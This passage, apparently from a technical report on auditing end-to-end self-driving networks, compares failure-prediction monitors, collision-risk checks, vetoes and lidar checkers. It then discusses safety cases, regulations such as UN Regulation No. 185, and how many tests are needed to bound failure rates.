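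In the results below, ROC-AUC is the probability that a random frame from just before a failure (a positive frame) gets a higher risk score than a random harmless frame, so guessing scores 0.5. The other columns are measured when at most 5% of harmless frames raise an alarm. Frame recall is the share of positive frames that raise an alarm. Event recall is the share of failures with at least one alarm in the two seconds before. The lead is the time from the first of those alarms to the failure, or zero if the failure was missed.

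| Network | Monitor | ROC-AUC | Frame recall | Event recall | Average lead (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 0.300 | 0.497 | 0.701 |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.145 | 0.505 | 0.633 |
| DriveTransformer | Task-Aware Risk | 0.570 | 0.060 | 0.431 | 0.532 |
| DriveTransformer | Task-Relevant Failure Detection | 0.496 | 0.046 | 0.320 | 0.337 |
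| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 0.439 | 0.725 | 1.124 |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.175 | 0.573 | 0.768 |
| UniAD | Task-Aware Risk | 0.506 | 0.042 | 0.339 | 0.455 |
| UniAD | Task-Relevant Failure Detection | 0.520 | 0.094 | 0.489 | 0.653 |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 0.559 | 0.713 | 1.229 |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.280 | 0.723 | 1.159 |
| VAD | Task-Aware Risk | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.739 | 0.870 |
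| VAD | Task-Relevant Failure Detection | 0.639 | 0.145 | 0.667 | 0.847 |

The probe ranks frames best for all three networks and adds at most 2.67% to their running time, but it doesn't always catch more failures than the other methods. On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency catches about as many, and on VAD, Task-Aware Risk catches the most despite its much lower ROC-AUC.

Part of the explanation is that scattered alarms raise event recall. A monitor that raised alarms on a random 5% of frames would raise at least one in the two seconds (40 frames) before 87% of failures (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), with an average lead of 1.17 seconds. Both figures are better than the probe's on DriveTransformer. The probe's frame recall of 0.300 is much better evidence that it detects something, because random alarms would achieve only a sixth of that. To compare monitors by the failures they catch, an auditor also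 has to count false alarms as separate events.

### Plans that keep changing

The idea for the temporal-consistency monitor comes from Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*. They convert the previous and current plans to the same coordinates and measure the distance between them over the period both cover.

Suppose a network plans to pass the van at constant speed, then half a second later detects the pedestrian and switches to gentle braking. In the car's new coordinates, the old waypoints are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 metres ahead, and the new ones are at 4.7, 8.8, 12.2, 15.0 and 17.2. The average distance between old and new waypoints is 3.4 metres, so the monitor may raise an alarm just as the car begins to respond correctly. If the network instead keeps its plan to drive straight through the crossing point, the distance is zero and the monitor raises no alarm.

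Unstable plans still precede many failures (ROC-AUC 0.715 to 0.810). Instability may be a weaker warning sign in networks designed for smooth plans. Song and colleagues' network, MomAD, picks the candidate closest to its previous plan and refines it, so an unsafe plan could persist with little change.

### What the probe responds to

The two monitors that use other road users' states and forecasts did hardly better than guessing on DriveTransformer and UniAD, possibly because the readable outputs leave out information about coming failures that the features contain. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe learned from labelled failures of the same network and also reads ego and map features. Some of the failures were also red-light violations and route departures, which are hard to detect from forecasts for other road users.

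Liang and colleagues also retrained the probe for DriveTransformer on some of the features at a time:

| Features the probe reads | ROC-AUC | Event recall | Average lead (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users, ego and map | 0.833 | 0.497 | 0.701 |
| Ego and map | 0.813 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Road users and map | 0.784 | 0.310 | 0.504 |
| Road users and ego | 0.821 | 0.485 | 0.680 |
| Road users only | 0.812 | 0.394 | 0.561 |
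| Ego only | 0.795 | 0.495 | 0.704 |
| Map only | 0.784 | 0.372 | 0.516 |

The probe caught slightly more failures, and caught them slightly earlier, without the features of other road users. Removing the ego features did far more damage, including when Liang and colleagues deleted features from the trained probe without retraining it. The ego features may reveal an unstable plan or a plan to run a red light. They may also contain information about other road users, because DriveTransformer's queries exchange information at every layer. Small differences in the table deserve little weight. For example, adding the map to the road users' features lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.812 to 0.784, probably because of chance in training or overfitting.

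A risk of 0.9 beside the van means that the features resemble those from earlier frames that ended in failure. An auditor therefore can't tell from an alarm what the network predicted anyone would do. The network may have predicted that the pedestrian would step out but failed to plan for it, or it may have predicted that the pedestrian would wait. To distinguish these cases, the auditor needs the forecast or a probe trained on the pedestrian's future position.

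### The number of false alarms

At 20 frames a second, an hour of driving has 72,000 frames. If the car fails once in that hour, only 40 of them are positive, and the DriveTransformer probe would flag about 12 of those. If 5% of the harmless frames also raise an alarm, there are about 3,600 false alarm frames, which cluster because consecutive frames are similar. If each cluster lasts one second, a safety driver would get 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds, and would soon learn to ignore the monitor.

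The 5% rate is also somewhat artificial, because Liang and colleagues chose the threshold on the same routes they used to measure the results. A car in service needs a threshold fixed in advance. In a separate test, they applied the thresholds from the validation routes to 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark. The false-positive rate then ranged from 2.66% to 6.36%, and event recall from 0.500 to 0.723. At 6.36%, a car would produce almost 4,600 false-alarm frames an hour.

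The probe still ranked frames well on the new routes, with ROC-AUC between 0.769 and 0.923. All these routes are in CARLA, however, so the results don't show how the probe would perform with real camera images.

### Collision risk from planning and motion tokens

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares features and forecasts more fairly. Its monitors predict only collisions, using nuScenes recordings. A plan counts as a collision if it comes within a metre of where another road user went. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans did, depending on the network.

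RiskMonitor-T takes as input the planning and motion tokens, the lists of numbers from which the network decodes its plan and forecasts. RiskMonitor-G also takes the decoded forecasts, expressed as the displacement between each road user's forecast position and the ego vehicle's waypoint for the same moment. The baseline is a simple rule that applies the one-metre test to the network's most likely forecasts.

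Average precision, in the right half of the table, summarises how many alarms are correct as the threshold varies. Guessing would score about 8%.

| Network | ROC-AUC (%): rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G | Average precision (%): rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 78.6 | 82.4 | 90.3 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 61.8 |
| VAD | 71.6 | 85.1 | 90.7 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
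| GenAD | 76.9 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| SparseDrive | 77.8 | 87.6 | 90.8 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 54.6 |

The rule and RiskMonitor-T did not differ significantly in average precision on any network. The readable forecasts therefore contain a good deal of information about collisions, and the poor results of the forecast-based monitors in Liang and colleagues' tests may be due more to those monitors than to the forecasts. But the rule finds no conflict in 39% to 55% of the collisions, and it gives these a score of zero, the same as for a harmless plan.

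Adding the forecasts to the tokens improved both measures significantly on all four networks. The tokens probably contained much of this information already, since the networks decode the forecasts from them, but RiskMonitor-T had failed to extract it.

Xiong and colleagues also counted each run of consecutive false alarms as one event. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan would have led to a collision. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. They point out that 50 minutes of validation recordings are far too short to test a target such as one false alarm an hour.

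### Braking on an alarm

A warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on. Xiong and colleagues tested this with UniAD in NeuroNCAP, the simulator in which another car is on a collision course. When a monitor raised an alarm, the car UniAD was driving braked to a stop and stayed there.

| What triggers the braking | Collisions, average over types (%) | Standing car (%) | Oncoming car (%) | Crossing car (%) |
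|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (UniAD with its optimiser) | 63.9 | 36.6 | 85.2 | 70.0 |
| Rule on UniAD's forecasts | 33.3 | 1.4 | 81.6 | 16.8 |
| RiskMonitor-T | 26.5 | 6.0 | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 23.7 | 0.6 | 55.6 | 14.8 |

The rule sharply reduced collisions with stationary and crossing cars, which is further evidence that UniAD's planner made poor use of its own outputs. The rule hardly helped with oncoming cars, where the two learned monitors did better, probably because they raised the alarm earlier.

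These results overstate how useful the monitors would be in traffic. Every scenario contains a car on a collision course, so the tests don't penalise unnecessary stops. At the chosen thresholds, RiskMonitor-G raised alarms for 6% to 20% of the harmless plans in the validation data. Comparing the monitors with a car that brakes at the start of every run would show how much of the improvement depends on recognising danger.

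### Checking the plan against the network's own forecasts

An auditor compares waypoints with forecasts to find contradictions, and a veto can use the same comparison. SparseDrive's zeroing step is one such veto. A veto like this would also stop the invented two-feature network from driving into the car in front.

Such a veto works when the forecast is right but the planner has failed to use it. The checker can't catch errors in the forecasts themselves. For example, it can't help if the network wrongly forecasts that the pedestrian behind the van will stay at the kerb or, with UniAD's forecasts, if another car is about to steer towards the ego vehicle.

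The problem is worse when the network hasn't detected the road user, because there is no forecast to check. This was the case in 10.6% to 20.7% of the nuScenes collisions that Xiong and colleagues examined. With false alarms on 10% of harmless plans, one of their monitors, RiskMonitor-G, caught 17.5% of UniAD's collisions with undetected objects and 78.8% of those with detected ones. UniAD passes on only the road users it is tracking, so the monitor had little information about the others.

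On VAD, the same monitor caught 75.0% of collisions with undetected objects and 69.8% of other collisions. A likely reason is that it received VAD's 100 most confident queries, including some too uncertain to count as detections. An auditor should therefore check where the network discards uncertain detections and whether the monitor reads the features before or after that point.

Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes a selector that receives candidate plans from one or more planners, including VAD. A "safety gate" removes unsuitable candidates, and a ranking step picks the best of the rest. The built-in checks cover the vehicle's physical limits, map boundaries that it must not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. Despite the gate's name, they do not include a general comparison of the plan with other vehicles' forecast paths, although developers can add one. The selector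 is not yet active in version 2.0.0, so an auditor has to confirm that the software on the car runs it.

When separate software overrides the network's plan and stops the car, as in the CW-Net tests with a cyclist, the stop is not evidence that the network predicted anything. The log therefore needs to include both the original plan and the reason for the override.

### A separate sensor path

To catch errors in the network's forecasts, a checker needs information that doesn't come from the network. Autoware's *Intersection Collision Checker* gets this information from the lidar. It groups nearby laser points in the relevant lanes into objects, tracks them and estimates their speed from recent distance measurements. It then compares when the ego vehicle and each object would reach the place where their paths cross.

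Suppose the ego vehicle would reach that place in 3 seconds, and a group of points 30 metres from the place is approaching it at 8 metres per second. The object would arrive after 3.75 seconds. The 0.75-second difference is below the default limit of one second, so the checker judges the plan unsafe if the conflict lasts for half a second. The checker would do this even if the driving network had not detected the object.

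This checker has limitations too. It runs only when the car turns at an intersection, and its choice of lanes assumes that traffic drives on the left. By default, it counts an object as moving only after the object has moved at 1 metre per second or more for a full second. Confirming a conflict takes another half second, so a warning could take 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 15 metres. The checker also assumes that objects keep their speed, so it can't predict that a driver is about to accelerate. It checks only for vehicles, so it would not help with the pedestrian behind the van.

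The benefit of a second path depends on how often it fails at the same time as the first. Suppose the network misses 1 in 100 pedestrians and a lidar checker misses 1 in 20. If the failures were independent, both would miss 1 in 2,000. But some pedestrians, such as those behind a lorry, may be hard for both the cameras and the lidar to detect. If the checker misses 40% of the pedestrians that the network misses, both miss 1 in 250. An auditor should therefore measure the checker's miss rate on the network's misses, instead of multiplying the two overall rates.

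*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested a veto and a separate detection system around SparseDriveV2, a camera-only driving network. The detection system combines camera and lidar data, and a vision-language model checks some of what it finds. The tests ran in Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that includes many unusual hazards.

| Version | Collisions per route | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4 |
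| With a rule-based veto | 0.095 | 60.0 |
| With the separate detection system added | 0.050 | 74.0 |
| With a planner for alternative manoeuvres added | 0.145 | 83.4 |
| As above, with the simulator's true object data | 0.110 | 90.3 |

The veto alone prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that rejects its plan with no alternative can only do something cautious, such as brake. The separate detection system nearly halved the remaining collisions and raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. It found road users that had been missed and removed false detections that had caused needless interventions. The team had trained extra pedestrian and obstacle detectors for this benchmark, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

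When the car could also choose another manoeuvre, such as driving around an obstacle, it completed more routes but collided more often than when it only braked. Even this version intervened about 20 times per kilometre. Fail2Drive contains far more hazards than ordinary roads do, so an auditor would have to measure the rate again in normal traffic.

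## What the results can support in a safety case

Forecast scores, scene edits, probes and monitors each give evidence on a narrow question, but whoever approves the car has to decide whether it is safe enough for the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims (statements that can be true or false), evidence (such as test results), and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

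The argument is often the weakest part of a safety case. An average forecast error of 0.4 metres may be a good measurement, but it doesn't support a safety claim until someone writes out the reasoning that connects the two.

### A safety case for crossing pedestrians

The claim "The network anticipates crossing pedestrians in time" is too vague to test. A more precise claim would be that, in daytime driving at up to 10 metres per second, the plan brakes early enough for the car to stop when a pedestrian who is at least partly visible is about to step into the lane and braking can still prevent a collision. Completely hidden pedestrians need a separate claim, perhaps about how slowly the car passes parked vans.

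The four audit questions then become sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the features contain information that the pedestrian will enter the lane | A probe that clearly beats its controls on drives held out of training | A probe on the raw input does just as well |
| Report: the forecast shows the pedestrian entering the lane | Errors and calibration, scored separately for people who step out | A good average that comes from people who stay on the pavement |
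| Use: the plan depends on the information | The computation graph, scene edits, and changes to the features compared with random changes | The plan slows just as much for someone walking away from the road |
| Timing: the plan changes early enough | The time of the change, compared with the last moment at which braking still works | Computing time or brake delay uses up the margin |

The main claim can be true even if the report sub-claim is false, because the planning head may read the features correctly when the forecast head doesn't. Correct reporting is essential when a veto, a safety driver or a crash investigator relies on the forecast. Use implies presence, because if the plan responds specifically to where the pedestrian is going, the network must contain that information. A probe is most useful when the plan fails to respond, because it can help show whether the information was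 missing or unused.

The safety argument must also connect the plan to the car's movement, since a controller or separate software may change the path. Closed-loop tests of the complete system cover this step and are the most direct evidence that the car stops in time. They don't establish that the system predicted anything, because a car that drives very slowly past every parked van would also pass.

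This claim would be a small part of a complete safety case. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), by MISRA, which writes guidelines for automotive software, sets out claims for a whole transport service and covers the vehicle's parts from development to decommissioning.

### An argument from forecast accuracy alone

Suppose a developer offers as evidence that the forecast correctly put the pedestrian in the lane in 950 of 1,000 recorded crossings. Further tests then show that the plan responded to the pedestrian in 665 of those 950 cases, and early enough in 532 of the 665. Although the forecast was correct in 95% of crossings, it led to a timely response in only 53%.

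The forecast score would have been the same whether the plan responded to the forecasts every time or never. More recordings would make the 95% figure more precise but would provide no information about timing or whether the plan used the forecasts. For example, two versions of the Neural Motion Planner forecast equally well, but one collided almost twice as often as the other.

### What standards and regulations require

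Several standards and regulations now deal with automated driving or its machine-learned parts:

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | Published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
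| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of automated driving systems | Published in April 2025, under revision since December 2025 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving systems | Approved in June 2026, not binding until a country puts it into its own law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force |

A network that misses half-hidden pedestrians is a typical case for ISO 21448, because every component may be working as designed. UL 4600 requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the technology, so a network without readable forecasts can still qualify. ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with machine-learned components, from their training data to their use on the road. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety, including after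 the car goes into service.

The two UN regulations share most of their technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains that they apply to systems that do all the driving, at least in certain conditions. The manufacturer has to use a safety case to demonstrate that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or a designated assessor reviews that case. Separate UN rules cover driver assistance and leave the driver responsible at all times.

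Regulation No. 185 is binding on the countries that apply it. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will be considered adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. China has its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and considering a chapter on safety cases.

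*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records that Japan's representative told the UN forum for vehicle rules that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict criteria for credibility. An auditor who uses edited images or a simulator should therefore expect to justify them.

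None of this amounts to a clear rule on readable outputs. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists six groups of provisions in the draft, and none is specifically about explainability or intermediate outputs. In October 2026, Japan proposed a process for deciding whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises three concerns from Japan's paper: that outsiders have little insight into how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

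Approval authorities also need a way to judge the evidence. In 2025, Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI, partly because the authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). The group's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists poor documentation and traceability as a risk, and the formal version is due in June 2027. Britain has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

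For now, manufacturers have considerable freedom in how they argue their case. GlobalAutoRegs' proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that no single approach to the comparison with a careful human driver is presumed better, and that manufacturers should explain the one they use. An auditor can therefore offer probe results or scene edits as evidence, but has to explain why they support the claim.

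### What developers say about readable outputs

Several developers of largely learned driving systems present readable outputs as an advantage. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model that predicts other road users' behaviour and plans a path, which a separate layer on the car checks. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that an end-to-end network need not be hard to debug, because it can also produce readable intermediate outputs. The British company Wayve has shown LINGO-2, a driving model that generates written comments on its own driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo models generate written reasons for the paths they plan.

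These are the companies' own accounts, and a description of an output is not evidence that the plan depends on it. For example, in an independent, though open-loop, test of six networks including Alpamayo 1.5, Yang and colleagues found that the plans hardly changed when a pedestrian disappeared from the image.

The developers also publish evidence about driving performance. Waymo compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers, and outsiders can check part of the data because US regulators publish crash reports. Tesla reports the distance driven between crashes, but when a human supervises the system, that figure also reflects crashes the human prevented. Wayve and Nvidia describe extensive simulation alongside road tests. These results can support a claim about overall safety, but they don't show whether a car slowed because its network predicted what a pedestrian would do.

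An outside auditor may also have trouble getting access to the network. A British government paper suggests that suppliers could get approval for a driving system separately from the car it goes into, which would allow an independent audit that doesn't have to be repeated for every car model. The paper also warns that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker that buys its driving software should therefore have a contract that guarantees access to logs and features.

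### Do readable outputs belong in the argument?

Supporters argue that readable outputs make faults easier to find. If a car hits a pedestrian, engineers may be able to tell from the log whether the network never detected the person, predicted they would wait, or predicted the crossing and drove on. Each fault needs a different fix, and the crash alone doesn't reveal which one occurred. A forecast that repeatedly becomes correct half a second late can also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

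Critics reply that a readable output can point to the wrong cause of the car's behavior. PARA-Drive plans the same path with its forecast head switched off, and people who saw CW-Net's explanations accepted one that was false. These critics would base the safety case on how the car drives and on checks that don't rely on the network's readable outputs. European Commission researchers have tested such checks on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883 (guessing would score 0.5), and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are encouraging, but vehicles always get close before they crash, so the scores don't show how early either measure could warn of a crash.

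Supporters answer that good driving can also have the wrong cause. The version of DrivoR without cameras passed its merging tests because it had learned where to slow down, so that record would be a poor guide to how it would merge in an unfamiliar place. Knowing what a network responds to helps an auditor judge where else it is likely to drive well.

But an auditor can get that knowledge without any readable output, by editing scenes and comparing the network's plans. This is a strong point for the critics, although readable outputs still help the auditor choose which scenes to edit and work out why a plan failed to change.

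The disagreement is largely about how an output may be used. Engineers can use an untested forecast to guess where a fault lies, because they will check the guess before acting on it. A safety case can cite the forecast as the reason the car braked only if interventions show that the plan depends on the forecast or on the information used to produce it. Even then, the car's driving record is better evidence of how often the car fails.

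### How many tests are enough

Suppose a network passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Sixty tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 5%. A network that failed in 5% of such scenes would still pass all 60 tests 4.6% of the time. One failure in the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%. If engineers fix that failure, the auditor needs to test the new version on new scenes. Passing the same 60 would not restore the 5% bound, because the engineers worked on one of them.

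To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the network has to pass about 30,000 tests. Even that may not be enough for a large fleet. If each of the 25,000 robotaxis that Bolt plans met 20 crossing pedestrians a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50 failures a day, although not every failure would end in a collision.

A single test car that met 20 crossing pedestrians a day would need 1,500 days to collect 30,000 crossings. In a simulator, 30,000 scenes of 20 seconds each add up to only 167 hours of driving. Making the scenes realistic and independent of one another is much harder than running them.

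HUGSIM's 436 scenarios, for example, come from only about 70 recorded sequences. If a network passed all 436, the formula would give a bound of 0.7%. But if scenarios from the same sequence always succeeded or failed together, there would be about 70 independent tests, and the bound would be about 4%. The correct bound is probably between the two, so the auditor should report the number of separate streets and drives as well as the number of tests.

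Testing the sub-claims separately takes more tests than testing the whole system. Suppose an auditor runs 60 tests each for presence, use and timing, with no failures. Each failure rate then has an upper bound of 5% at 95% confidence, but the failures could affect different pedestrians, so the total rate could be as high as 15%. Any of the three bounds could also be wrong, which can reduce the overall confidence to 85%. To bound the total at 5% with 95% confidence, each sub-claim would need about 244 tests without a failure. Sixty closed-loop tests of the whole system without a failure give the same bound, although they don't explain the result.

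### Why the auditor's scenes do not represent the road

An auditor looks for difficult scenes because easy ones rarely reveal a fault, so the failure rate in those scenes is not the failure rate on the road. Suppose 5% of crossing pedestrians come from behind a parked vehicle, and the network fails for 10% of them but only 0.1% of the others. An audit with equal numbers of both would find a failure rate of about 5%. On the road, the rate would be 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%.

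This correction requires good data on how common each kind of scene is, which varies by city. The scenes within each group also have to be typical of that group. If the auditor picked the hardest scenes with parked vans, the 10% is too high even for pedestrians behind vans.

The correction can't account for situations that nobody thought to include. If the audit has no scenes with a child running after a ball, it provides no estimate for them, however many other scenes the network passes. ISO 21448 treats the search for unknown hazardous situations as a separate task. An auditor can help by adding a random sample from ordinary drives, which shows how often the network fails, while the chosen scenes help explain why.

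### When the network is retrained

Retraining changes the network's weights, so a result applies only to the version tested. A UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained network as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer has to validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled software update.

Old probes are particularly unreliable after retraining. In the invented network with two features, retraining could swap which feature holds the gap and which holds the speed without changing the driving. A probe trained to read the gap would then report a speed of 10 metres per second as a gap of 10 metres. The thresholds of a monitor that reads hidden features can become wrong in the same way.

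Some of the work remains useful. The computation graph stays valid if the code hasn't changed, and the auditor can reuse the scripts and edited scenes. But if developers have seen the scenes, they may have trained on them, so the auditor should keep some secret. Comparing the old and new plans scene by scene quickly shows what changed, but the old version's statistics don't carry over to the new one. If the old network passed 30,000 tests and the new one has passed 60, the bound for the new one is still 5%, unless the developer can show that the change could not have affected how the network responds to pedestrians.

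An audit of a full network doesn't cover compressed versions of it, such as the much smaller version of Alpamayo 2 Super that runs in the car. New cameras, a different controller or a change to the arbitration layer can also invalidate parts of an audit.

Frequent updates make repeated audits expensive. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators oversee AI mainly through the manufacturer's processes for data, testing and updates, partly to avoid repeating the approval for every new model. Good processes make it more likely that someone will notice a fault, but they don't replace rerunning the tests, because even a well-managed update can produce a network that forecasts pedestrians as accurately as before but brakes for fewer of them.

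### What an audit report should state

A reader should be able to tell from the report which system the auditor tested and how far the results reach. The report should include:

- the exact version of the network and its weights, whether engineers had compressed it, and which controller and safety software ran with it
- the claim under test, with the speeds, weather, roads and road users it covers, and the definition of a failure
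- the computation graph for driving, with every link between the readable outputs and the plan
- how the auditor chose the scenes, how many there were, how many separate drives they came from, and whether the developer had seen them
- the results for presence, report, use and timing separately, including any of the four that the auditor did not test
- every failure and every excluded case, with the reason for the exclusion, and an upper bound on the failure rate
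- the controls for each probe and intervention, and the checks on the quality of edited images
- which tests were open-loop and which closed-loop, and the brake and computing delays they assumed
- what access the auditor had to the code, features and logs, who paid for the audit, and which results come from the developer
- the changes after which the audit no longer applies.

For the van scene, a finding might read: "In 60 closed-loop scenes from 60 different streets, version 4.2 stopped for the pedestrian every time, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in scenes of this kind is 5%. In 40 of the scenes we turned the pedestrian away from the road, and in 31 of those the car no longer braked. In the other nine it still braked, and we did not find out why. We did not test at night."
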